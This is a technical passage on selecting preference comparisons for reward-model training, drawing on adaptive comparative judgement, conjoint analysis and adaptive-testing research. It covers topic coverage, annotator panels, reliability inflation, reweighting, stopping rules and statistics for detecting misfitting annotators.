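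Two problems can leave a whole topic with hardly any labels. The first is misplaced confidence, which keeps P(1 − P) low even where the model is wrong. The second is weak features. If the language model represents Swahili poorly, the feature differences between Swahili responses might be half as long as those between English ones. Each Swahili comparison would then appear to carry a quarter as much information as an English one, however different the responses seem to a Swahili speaker.

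Pooling different kinds of judgement can hide a gap too. Suppose annotators have judged 5,000 medical comparisons for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness. A single matrix M would show medicine as well covered. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate matrix for each objective and updates only the matrix for the objective an annotator is about to judge. A developer could also keep a separate matrix for each annotator group.

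Over many batches, neglect makes the labelled data drift away from the prompts that people actually send. *IRDS* (2026), a method for choosing training problems with checkable answers, offers a way to measure this. It sorts the material into clusters and calculates an effective number of clusters:

N = exp(−Σ q log q)

where q is each cluster's share of the selected data. Four equal topics give N = 4. If one topic takes 85% and the others 5% each, N falls to 1.8. The method's own selection rule, which penalizes redundancy in a D-optimal way, covered more clusters on all three models tested than rules that ranked problems by a single score.

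### Evidence that coverage helps

*Data-DPO* (2026) selects examples for training models that handle images and text. One of its scores predicts which examples the model will respond to most readily. Selecting 10% of the data by this score alone gave an overall performance of 92.33, worse than the 95.30 from random selection. Adding a diversity term to the score raised performance to 99.26, and combining the diversity term with a quality score instead raised it to 100.21. The original score probably concentrated the selection in a narrow, easy region of the data.

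Variety among responses also matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested one selection method for preference data with different sets of language models writing the responses. The gain, averaged over four measures, was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.017 with the 15 largest, and 0.073 with the 15 smallest. It was 0.090 with ten models, the five largest and five smallest. Large models may write such similar responses that choosing between them provides little information.

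Developers can get variety without having annotators judge every pair. In *TaP* (2025), 65 models answered each prompt, which made 2,080 possible pairs. The researchers grouped the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, leaving ten pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a selection rule that gives less weight to comparisons that resemble those already labelled. For a fixed budget, variety among prompts probably matters more than variety among the responses to each one. A theoretical bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) favours generating one response per prompt for as many prompts as possible when every response uses the same share of the budget. That bound applies to training the language model, and a comparison needs at least two responses, but the same reasoning favours new prompts over extra pairs from old ones.

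Diversity alone is a poor goal, however. *DIVE* (2025) reports that maximizing it could make a model less accurate, perhaps because the most unusual responses are often bad. The researchers therefore removed poor responses before selecting for variety. A few bad responses are useful for training a reward model, which has to learn to score them low, but a batch full of strange ones would be a waste.

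This evidence supports coverage in general more than quotas for named topics. Most of it comes from measuring variety in a model's own features, which fails when those features are weak. Topic labels from people or a separate classifier provide a check that doesn't depend on the reward model.

### Which prompts belong in the mix

A testing programme can justify its quotas with a blueprint. Wang and Zhang report that Smarter Balanced, a consortium of American states, based its school tests on the Common Core, a set of published learning standards. The designers therefore know what the tests should cover, even though people may dislike the standards. Reward models have no such document. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 described its prompts only as "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases".

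The obvious target is the mix of topics in real use, so if 8% of users' prompts are about health, 8% of the comparisons should be too. The reward model's average accuracy on such data is a fair guide to how well it will do for users, and the developer doesn't have to decide whose problems are most important. Oversampling some topics can also skew what the reward model prefers. The more cautious response often wins in comparisons about weapons or self-harm, so if those comparisons dominate the data, the reward model may start to prefer caution in general, including when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program.

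Matching the mix of prompts to real use gives very little data on rare prompts, including some where a bad response does the most harm. If one prompt in a thousand comes from someone in a medical emergency, a proportional sample of 10,000 comparisons will include about ten such prompts. Real use also reflects who finds the product useful now. If a model is poor at Swahili, few people will use it in Swahili, so proportional sampling will collect little Swahili data and the model will stay poor at it.

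A simple calculation shows how far the answer depends on the stakes. Assume that the reward model learns each topic separately and that its squared error on a topic is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. If a topic makes up a share w of use, and errors there are c times as costly as elsewhere, the total cost is lowest when n is proportional to √(wc). For a topic that makes up 0.1% of use:

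| Cost of an error, relative to other topics | Best share of the labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 76% |

Even with equal stakes, the rare topic's share of labels should be about 30 times its share of use, because the first few labels on a topic are the most useful. Real reward models share features between topics, so labels on common prompts help with rare ones, and the right share for the rare topic is probably lower. The larger difficulty is that people disagree about the value of c, which the formula doesn't determine.

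There are strong reasons to oversample rare, high-stakes topics, but little basis for choosing a particular amount. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum for each of these topics and allocate the remaining comparisons in proportion to real use. The developer should also keep a separate test set in natural proportions, with at least 60 or so extra comparisons for each important topic. At 80% accuracy, 60 comparisons give a standard error of about five percentage points. If the training mix differs from real use, weighting can correct for some of the difference.

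### Whose judgements to collect

The disagreement about people goes deeper, because it concerns what annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's own views to cases that the developer has no time to judge. The developer should hire people who will reproduce its judgements, and it can overrule them.
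- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact. Finding out whether a medical claim is true takes experts, while finding out what a community considers offensive takes a representative sample of it.
- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, like a small legislature. They then need to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer has to accept their decisions.

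*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators for its human judgements, with some of the paper's authors helping. A group this small is a sensible choice for applying one set of standards consistently, but it couldn't represent the public.

Quotas seem to help when representation is the goal. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method for choosing citizens' assemblies. They selected 145 annotators from a public dataset to form a panel that matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group making up 10% of adults got 14 or 15 places. They trained one set of models on the panel's judgements alone. For another set, they used everyone's judgements but gave more weight to people who were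 more likely to be selected for a panel.

They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles drawn from the views of a separate, representative US panel. The models trained on the quota panel ranked above those trained on weighted data, which ranked above those trained on everyone equally. This order held under six ways of combining the rankings. The quota panel's models ranked highest even though using the panel meant discarding data. However, the main experiments used a single panel, and some of its members lived outside the United States. The quotas and the principles were also both meant to reflect the US public, so the result can't show which public a developer should match.

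Adaptive selection can undo this balance. If a program sends 400 comparisons to a very consistent annotator and 40 to another, ordinary training gives the first person about ten times as much influence. Sana and colleagues prevent this by dividing each person's contribution by the number of comparisons they supplied. Screening out careless annotators can also change the mix. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers should therefore recheck the quotas after any screening.

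Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotator role that suits each. Different parts of the batch would then need different annotator quotas. Clinicians could judge whether medical answers are accurate, a representative panel could judge what is offensive, and trained staff could judge whether a response follows company policy.

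## Estimating scores and precision from comparisons that were chosen adaptively

Adaptive selection can distort both the scores a developer calculates from annotators' choices and the estimates of how precise those scores are. The clearest evidence comes from adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) of student essays. Early ACJ studies often reported higher reliability than ordinary marking achieves, but part of that reliability came from how the program chose the pairs.

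### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Researchers usually report the precision of comparative judgement as scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = (variance of estimates − mean squared standard error) / variance of estimates

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, explain that people interpret scale separation reliability (SSR) as the proportion of true variance in the estimated scores. If the variance of the estimates is 2 and the mean squared standard error is 0.4, SSR is 0.80. If the variance rises to 4 while the mean squared standard error stays at 0.4, SSR rises to 0.90, although nobody has learned more about which essays are better.

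Adaptive pairing can spread the estimates out in this way. Suppose all the essays are equally good, so every judgement is a coin toss. One essay wins three of its first four comparisons, against opponents with scores of 0. Its estimate is then 1.10, the score at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75% chance of beating them. It wins five of its next ten comparisons. If the program picks those ten opponents at random, the essay has 8 wins out of 14 against average opponents, and its estimate falls to 0.29. If the program picks opponents with estimates of about 1.10, the model predicts that an essay with a score of 1.10 will win half the time, so the estimate stays at 1.10. The later comparisons don't correct for the essay's early luck, because its opponents were equally lucky.

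Some of those lucky essays will also win most of their comparisons with one another, which will raise their estimates further. The program rarely selects the comparisons that would contradict the early results, such as one between a lucky essay and an unlucky one.

In simulations by Bramley and Wheadon, adaptive pairing produced scale separation reliability (SSR) values above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero. An SSR above 0.8 means that the variance of the estimated scores is more than five times their mean squared standard error.

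Ordinary adaptive tests avoid this problem, as Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022) explain in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*. A lucky test taker gets harder items, but the luck doesn't change the items' estimated difficulties, which were fixed by calibration before the test. In ACJ, however, every opponent's score is estimated from the same session.

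### Testing the inflation on real essays

Alastair Pollitt, who helped to develop ACJ, objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real judging. In response, *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) used human judgements of English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. Eighteen examiners compared 150 essays in pairs that a program chose adaptively, averaging 14.4 judgements per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with 13.3 judgements per essay. The first group also judged nearly every possible pairing among 20 of the essays, which provided a scale that adaptive selection had not stretched.

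The adaptive session had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after the researchers used the 20 essays to correct for the stretching. The random session had a reliability of 0.72.

If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, a random session would need more than 12 times as many comparisons to get from 0.72 to 0.97, but only about twice as many to reach 0.84. A developer who trusted the reported 0.97 would therefore greatly overestimate how many comparisons adaptive selection had saved.

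Even the corrected figure may overstate the adaptive session's reliability. The researchers also compared both scales with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different set of essays. The scale from the random session correlated slightly better with these marks. The two sessions used different judges, so this slight difference doesn't show that random pairing is better. However, the adaptive scale's higher reliability came with no visible gain in validity.

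Another check is to run two sessions with separate teams of judges and correlate their scores. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the reported reliability was 0.95 but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work using the same program, the reported reliability was about 0.9 and the teams' scores correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so the inflation in reported reliability is not always severe.

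Researchers with only one session can estimate split-halves reliability by splitting the data in two and correlating the scores from each half. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list this as the other estimate in wide use. With adaptive data the halves are not independent, because the program used judgements from both to choose the pairs, so two separate sessions are a better test.

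### Limiting the adaptation and correcting the scores

Kimbell, who led the project that created ACJ, accepts that the original program inflated reliability. The company running the software found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. Each round gives every essay one more comparison. Starting from text similarity, as De Vrindt and colleagues did, shortens this early period. The company's researchers recommended keeping paired essays at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, and ignoring the reliability figure until after 15 rounds with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger. According to Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would remove the inflation.

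The wider gap sacrifices much of the information that adaptive pairing is supposed to gain. The original program aimed for a gap of 0.67:

| Pairing | Favourite's chance of winning | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| Gap of 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| Gap of 2.5 | 92% | 28% |
| Random, if true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 | Varies | 50% on average |

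Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. At that value, pairing essays 1.5 apart yields only slightly more information per comparison than random pairing, and pairing them 2.5 apart yields less. However, random pairing yields relatively little information about the best and worst essays, because most of the essays they are compared with are far from them on the scale.

A developer can also keep the adaptive pairs and change how the program estimates the scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed the GCSE judgements. They looked at the standard deviation of the estimated scores, which should be about the same in every column because the 150 essays were the same:

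| Estimation method | Adaptive session | Random session | All judgements combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Penalty based on the share of comparisons won | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Penalty based on an imaginary average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Penalty based on the predicted chance against every other essay | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same penalty, made stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

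A penalty keeps scores finite when an essay has won or lost every comparison, and it pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The most common penalty in comparative judgement depends on the share of comparisons an essay has won, and is zero for an essay that has won half, such as 10 of 20. It works for random pairs but hardly affects adaptively chosen ones, because an essay that is always compared with closely matched essays wins about half the time, however inflated its score is.

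The penalty in the last two rows works better because it depends on the essay's average predicted probability of beating each of the others. If that average is 95%, the milder version subtracts 0.27 of a win from the essay's record before estimating its score. The stronger version worked well for the adaptive session but seemed to compress the scores from the random session too much, so the right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was.

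Hamilton and Tawn's preferred correction doesn't require knowing the exact strength. It treats the estimated scores as true and simulates the whole adaptive session many times, choosing new pairs each time based on the simulated results. If an essay's estimated score is 3.0 but the simulated sessions estimate it at 3.8 on average, the method overshoots by 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. In simulations with 100 essays and 20 rounds, this correction brought the average error close to zero for three different distributions of true scores.

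They couldn't apply this correction to the GCSE judgements because nobody could supply the pairing program's exact specification. A developer who may want to use the correction should save the selection code, settings and model version used for each batch.

### Comparing new work with a fixed reference set

Bramley and Vitello suggested that ACJ could avoid the inflation by working more like a test with calibrated items, and Verhavert and colleagues built such a system. Judges first compare a set of reference essays in near-random pairs until the scores are reliable, and the program then holds those scores constant. Judges compare each new essay with one from the middle of the reference set. The program estimates the new essay's score from the result and picks the reference essay closest to that estimate for the next comparison. New essays are never compared with each other, so one that wins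 by chance can't inflate another essay's score.

The researchers tested the method on 160 economics essays. Fifteen examiners made about 30 judgements per essay, which gave a reliability of 0.91. The researchers then removed 20 of the essays and had ten of the examiners place them again, with ten comparisons each. They did this with four versions of the reference set, three of them based on only the earlier judgements:

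| Reliability of the reference set | Standard deviation of the 20 new estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.40 |
| 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 0.91 | 2.23 |

The same 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15 on the original scale. The best reference set almost eliminated the stretching, while the worst set's scores were themselves exaggerated, which made the new estimates exaggerated too. The examiners had seen the essays before and always used the best set last, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a simulation with accurate reference scores, the spread of the new estimates matched the true spread. After 20 comparisons, the average reliability of an individual essay's estimate was 0.93, compared with 0.77 with near-random pairing. These figures exclude the work of calibrating the reference set.

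A developer who ranks a fixed collection of responses can use a reference set directly. A reference set is less useful for a reward model, which doesn't estimate a separate score for each response. The closest equivalent for a reward model is a large first batch of randomly chosen comparisons.

### The winner's curse in market research

Market researchers had a similar dispute over conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product by asking them to compare whole products. In the adaptive version, a program chooses each person's next question from their previous answers. For many years the leading software tried to pick pairs of products that the person would find almost equally attractive, then asked how strongly they preferred one to the other.

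Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that this rule creates a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value. Likewise, the program tends to have underestimated the difference between the pair it predicts to be closest.

Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 12 points to someone and a logo is worth 10. The program first asks the person to compare the two features, then asks about only the one that seems less valuable. The true difference is 2, but the person's comparison contains an error of +5 or −5, each equally likely. If the error is +5, the handle seems to be worth 7 more than the logo. The program then asks about the logo, gets an answer of 10 on average, and estimates that the handle is worth 17. If the error is −5, the logo seems to be worth 3 more than the handle.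 The program then asks about the handle, gets 12 on average, and estimates that the logo is worth 15.

Averaged over both cases, the estimates are 14.5 for the handle and 12.5 for the logo. Both are 2.5 too high, which is a larger proportion of the logo's smaller value. The bias arises because the error in the first answer determines which question comes next, even though neither answer is itself biased.

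Hauser and Toubia found the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 people and ten features. After 20 questions, the program overestimated the least valuable feature by 18% and the most valuable by 12%. When they kept the program's questions but generated new errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. This is good evidence that the bias arose because errors in the answers affected which questions came next.

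They also analysed real answers about laptop bags. The estimated response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions than for fixed ones, so there was no sign that people answer more carefully when the options are nearly tied. This may apply to annotators too, since most selection rules give them more nearly tied pairs than random selection would.

The bias may not carry over, because reward models usually learn from binary choices instead of ratings. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for binary choices in simulations, found no significant difference in bias from fixed questions, and concluded that adaptive choice questions do not appear to be biased. But they tested only that method, and ACJ also uses binary choices, so having annotators choose instead of rate does not guarantee unbiased estimates. Hauser and Toubia did find bias with ratings, and training on graded answers,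 such as "slightly better" and "much better", is closer to that case.

### When estimation can ignore the selection rule

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that an analyst can ignore the adaptive selection once the data are in. They rely on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data can reveal about a model's parameters is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible set of parameters. For adaptively chosen comparisons, the likelihood has two parts:

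P(data | β) = ∏ P(choice t | comparison t, β) × ∏ Q(comparison t | earlier comparisons and choices)

Q is the probability that the program selects a particular comparison. It depends on the earlier choices, which the developer has recorded, but not on the true β, which the program has no access to. Q is therefore the same for every candidate β and doesn't affect which one fits best. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate as it would if someone had picked those comparisons at random and got the same answers. A Bayesian analysis with the same prior also gives the same posterior.

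Both sides can be right, as a coin-tossing example shows. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads divided by the number of tosses. If the results are tail, tail, head, the estimate is 1/3, just as it would be if the person had planned to toss three times. But over many repetitions, stopping at the first head gives an average estimate of 0.69, while a fixed number of tosses gives 0.50. If the person waits for 100 heads instead, the average is within 0.003 of 0.50. Hamilton and Tawn use a similar analogy to explain ACJ. The rule for selecting comparisons doesn't change the best estimate from a given set of judgements, but it makes some misleading sets more likely.

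Hauser and Toubia show that a common estimation method can be wrong on average after a realistic number of questions. Liu, Otter and Allenby show that the selection rule adds no information beyond what the likelihood already contains. Their argument requires a correct model and a complete record, and it doesn't imply that estimates from a small sample will be right on average.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument from ratings to choices and show why the complete record matters. They point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation left out of the estimation the initial answers that had guided the program's questions. In their own simulation, 10,000 people with different tastes chose among travel plans in 16 rounds. The first two rounds offered random plans, and a program tailored the rest to each person's earlier choices. The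 average value of access to public transport was 1.00:

| Rounds used in the estimation | Estimated value of public transport |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.96 |
| 1 to 16 | 0.99 |
| 3 only | 1.91 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.18 |
| 3 to 16 | 1.00 |

Leaving out the random rounds nearly doubled the estimate at first. This bias faded as later rounds accumulated, though some other estimates were still inaccurate after all 14.

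The missing rounds did so much harm because each person had their own tastes. The plans someone saw in round 3 reflected those tastes, but the estimation treated the plans and tastes as unrelated. A reward model with a single β for all annotators is less vulnerable. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the probability of each choice depends only on β and the comparison, so dropping the first batch wastes data without biasing the estimate in large samples. The problem returns if the reward model has separate parameters for each annotator and the program chooses each annotator's comparisons based on their past answers. With either kind of model, dropping judgements because of their outcomes, such as contradicting the model, causes bias.

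### Training a reward model on adaptive data

Ordinary likelihood training is safe when the model is roughly correct, the developer keeps all the judgements, and there are many more judgements than weights. When judgements are scarce, the developer also needs a prior or penalty, just as they would with random comparisons. Under these conditions, correcting for the selection rule would only add noise.

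A reward model is never exactly correct, however, so its best-fitting weights are a compromise that depends on which comparisons the program chose. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 73% of chat comparisons but only 50% of coding ones, the length difference is the same in every comparison, and the model has one weight for length that covers both. If users' requests are half chat and half coding, the model should predict that the longer response wins 62% of the time. If the adaptive program takes 90% of its comparisons from chat, the model will predict 71%. It will then overrate long answers to coding questions more than a model fitted to users' actual mix of requests would, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't help.

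Reweighting can restore the intended balance. The developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by

weight = share in the target mix / share in the selected data

Here each chat comparison gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each coding comparison gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With these weights, the prediction returns to 62%. The model is still wrong about each topic separately. A feature that lets the effect of length differ between topics would be a better solution, if the developer knew it was needed.

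Reweighting makes the estimates less precise because it gives a few comparisons most of the influence. The effective number of comparisons is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each comparison's weight. For 1,000 comparisons in these proportions, the effective number is 360.

The weight for an individual comparison depends on the probability that the program would select it. A program that always takes the highest-scoring comparisons gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for that. The program therefore has to include some randomness. If it draws a fifth of its comparisons uniformly at random from the pool, no weight needs to exceed 5, whatever rule it uses for the rest.

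Correcting the selection bias does not always improve a neural network. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives suitable weights for active learning, but also finds that the bias from adaptive selection can help when a network has many parameters and little data. Such a network tends to overfit, and the selection bias can partly cancel the bias from overfitting. A developer should therefore train the reward model with and without the weights and compare the results on a random test set. The weights are most likely to help a small or linear model trained on plenty of data from a badly skewed selection.

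### Why the test set has to be random

A reward model's accuracy on adaptively chosen comparisons is a poor estimate of its accuracy in general. Suppose half the pool is close calls, on which the model agrees with annotators 60% of the time, and half is clear cases, on which it agrees 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the pool is 75%, but the same model would score 63% on a batch with 90% close calls. A developer who compared two selection rules by testing each rule's model on the comparisons that rule chose might favour whichever rule chose easier ones.

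The developer should draw the test set at random before adaptive selection begins, because a random sample of the remaining comparisons will be too easy if the program has already selected most of the close ones. The test comparisons must also stay out of training and out of the calculations that choose new comparisons. The test will also be too easy if it uses the same prompts as the training data, so it is better to set aside whole prompts for it.

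The developer can also check precision without relying on the Fisher information formula by comparing predicted with actual win rates on the random test set, the same comparison that helps decide when to begin adapting. If scores have spread out too far, as they do in ACJ, responses predicted to win 90% of the time will win less often than that.

With 1,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Two versions of a reward model can be compared more precisely, because only the comparisons on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 50 of the 1,000 and the new version is right on 30 of those, its accuracy is one percentage point higher, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

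### Deciding when to stop

ACJ programs can use reliability as a stopping rule, much as adaptive tests use the standard error. *Adaptivity*, RM Compare's description of its ACJ software, says administrators can end a session at any time, for instance when it reaches the reliability they want.

A program that overstates precision will stop too early. In the example at the start of this section, the mean squared standard error was 0.4 and inflation had raised the variance of the estimates from 2 to 4. A program with a target reliability of 0.90 would stop there. Without the inflation, reliability would be 0.80, and the mean squared error would have to fall to 0.2 to reach the target. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, the program would stop after about half the necessary comparisons.

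Verhavert and colleagues apply a stopping rule to each essay separately:

reliability of one estimate = 1 − (standard error)² / (variance of the reference scores)

A target reliability of 0.90 with a reference standard deviation of 2.13 requires a standard error of at most 0.67, which takes at least nine comparisons even if every pair is perfectly matched. In a study with real judges, 11 of the 20 essays reached the target within the limit of ten comparisons.

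A poor reference set can inflate the variance in this formula, although new essays can't. With a target reliability of 0.70, the 20 essays needed 105 comparisons in total when the reference set had a reliability of 0.91. They needed only 76 when it had a reliability of 0.50, but the estimates were less accurate. Verhavert and colleagues suggest that tired judges or harder pairs might explain why the better set needed more comparisons. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the scores in the poorer set had a standard deviation of 2.75, so the program accepted a standard error of 1.5 instead of 1.2.

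Overestimated item discrimination has the same effect in ordinary adaptive tests. In the worst case that Olea and colleagues simulated, a test set to stop at a target standard error would end with only about 71% of the information it needed.

For a reward model, the equivalent is √v, the standard error of a predicted score difference. This estimate is usually too small because the formula for v assumes that the features are fixed, the model is correct and every judgement is independent. It therefore does not account for the quirks of a response that appears in many comparisons. The developer can get a more realistic figure by resampling whole prompts with replacement, retraining the model on each sample and measuring how much its predictions vary.

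If a program checks its precision after every batch and stops the first time it meets the target, it is more likely to stop when it happens to overestimate precision, which is a form of winner's curse. Setting a minimum number of comparisons, or requiring two successive batches to meet the target, reduces this risk.

Accuracy on the random test set is a safer basis for deciding when to stop collecting comparisons than the model's own standard errors. The developer can stop when another batch no longer improves accuracy enough to justify its cost. A one-point gain on 1,000 test comparisons can easily be noise, so it makes sense to look at the trend over several batches. The developer should also keep a second random set out of this decision and use it once, to measure the finished model's accuracy.

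## Detecting annotators and comparisons that the model does not fit

The methods for choosing comparisons and measuring precision assume that annotators choose roughly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Testing programmes make a similar assumption about test takers and check it by looking for misfit, a systematic gap between people's answers and the model's predictions. Adaptive selection weakens the usual checks, so a developer has to plan for those checks when choosing the comparisons.

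### What testing programmes check

Person fit is how plausible someone's answers are given their estimated ability. *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000) describes the typical misfitting pattern as many wrong answers to easy items and many right answers to hard ones. Someone may answer this way because they saw some questions beforehand, guessed, or stopped trying.

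Item fit is how well an item's stored difficulty and discrimination predict the answers to it. Testers usually measure it by grouping people by estimated ability and comparing the observed share of correct answers in each group with the expected share. *The Effect of Nonignorable Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Test* (2014) points out that these statistics were developed for fixed tests. In an adaptive test, an item goes mainly to people whose ability is close to its difficulty, so it gets few answers from anyone else.

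Testing programmes also watch for drift, a change in an item's properties over time. For instance, an item that leaks gets easier. They also compare people of equal ability from different groups to find items that work differently across those groups. A probability question about cricket may be harder for people who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics.

Misfitting items seem to do little damage to adaptive test scores. DeMars (2022), in *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing*, found little practical impact even when 30% of the items misfitted, though standard errors then tended to be too low for people of higher ability. The simulations in *CAT and Item Misfit* also gave stable ability estimates. Misfit probably does more harm to reward models. When test items misfit in different ways, their errors can partly cancel, but in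 the earlier example of a single weight for length in both chat and coding, thousands of comparisons can push that weight in the same wrong direction.

A comparison usually gets only one judgement, which is too little to check the model's fit, so a developer can check groups of comparisons instead. Suppose the model predicts that the longer response will win 60% of 400 comparisons about cooking, and annotators choose it in 68%. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. To detect drift, the developer can include the same few dozen comparisons in every batch, have new annotators judge them each time, and see whether the choices change.

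### Why even comparisons hide careless answers

Most misfit statistics start from the standardized residual. Let p be the predicted chance that an annotator picks the favourite, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The residual is

z = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The denominator is the standard deviation of y, so a large z means that the choice was surprising. For different favourites, z takes these values:

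| Favourite's predicted chance, p | z if the favourite wins | z if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | +0.65 | −1.53 |
| 80% | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.23 | −4.36 |

When the model gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, z² is 1 whichever one the annotator picks, so it can't distinguish an annotator who reads both responses carefully from one who tosses a coin.

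Comparisons that the model considers even can still reveal an annotator's consistent habit. In *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, Bergstrom (1990) suggests suspecting misfit when someone who should get about half the items right gets a very different share. An annotator's choices aren't right or wrong, but the developer can count other things, such as how often the annotator picks the longer response. An annotator who does so in 32 of 40 comparisons that the model considers even probably gives length more weight than the model does. Such counts would not detect an annotator who chooses at random.

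### Person-fit statistics in adaptive tests

The best-known person-fit statistic, l_z, measures how probable a whole set of answers is. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, write it as a weighted sum of residuals:

l_z = Σ(X − p)w / √(Σp(1 − p)w²), where w = log(p/(1 − p))

Here X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted chance of a right answer. Large negative values of the statistic indicate misfit. At p = 0.9, the weight is 2.2, so a wrong answer adds −1.98 to the numerator and a right one adds 0.22. At p = 0.5, the weight is zero, so the answer doesn't count.

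Testers usually assume that l_z follows a standard normal distribution when people answer as the model predicts. According to Gorney and colleagues, this holds only if the test has infinitely many items and l_z is calculated from the person's true ability. Using an estimated ability makes the spread too small, so testers miss some misfit. A short test skews the distribution, which causes false alarms. They propose three corrections that address both problems at once and that kept false alarms under control in their simulations.

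A more basic problem is that adaptive testing pulls l_z toward zero for everybody. Suppose the items all have the same discrimination, and at the final ability estimate the person has a 55% chance of answering each one correctly. The weights in l_z are then equal and cancel out, leaving only the difference between the observed and expected number of right answers. Maximum likelihood picks the ability at which those two numbers match, so l_z is exactly zero. Real adaptive tests match items to ability less perfectly, so the effect is weaker. *The null distribution of person-fit statistics for conventional and adaptive tests* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 1999) reports simulations of adaptive tests in which neither l_z nor a corrected version followed its theoretical distribution.

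Their 2000 report found an exception. When items had several ordered scores instead of just right and wrong, a version of l_z kept a nearly normal distribution even in adaptive tests. This is probably because an extreme score can be surprising even when the expected score is in the middle. The same should be true of graded preferences. Suppose the model gives "much better" a 10% chance in each direction for two similar responses, "slightly better" 25% in each direction and "about equal" 30%. With these answers scored from −2 to 2, z² is 3.1 for "much better" and 0 for "about equal". A developer can therefore learn something about an annotator from close comparisons if the answers are graded, but not if they are two-way choices.

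Testers also borrowed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, from factory quality control. It keeps two running totals of the residuals, T = X − p, and resets each one whenever it crosses zero:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + T)

C⁻ = min(0, previous C⁻ + T)

The program flags the person if either total passes a limit, which testers usually set by simulation. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, but gets tired and misses six of the next seven. Each miss adds −0.5 and the one right answer adds 0.5, so C⁻ reaches −2.5, whereas l_z gives all seven answers zero weight. The resets also keep a good start from masking a later decline.

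Wan and Keller's *Using CUSUM to Detect Aberrance* credits Bradlow, Weiss and Cho with first using CUSUM in an adaptive test, in 1998. They looked for warm-up effects, fatigue, gaps in expertise and general lack of fit. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found in simulations that CUSUM detected misfit better than other statistics (*CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing*, 2001), but their earlier report found that its success depended on the kind of misbehaviour (*Person fit based on statistical process control in an adaptive testing environment*, 1998). *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing* proposes statistics that test for a single change point, to catch abrupt changes. These might help detect an annotator who starts copying a chatbot's answers halfway through a job.

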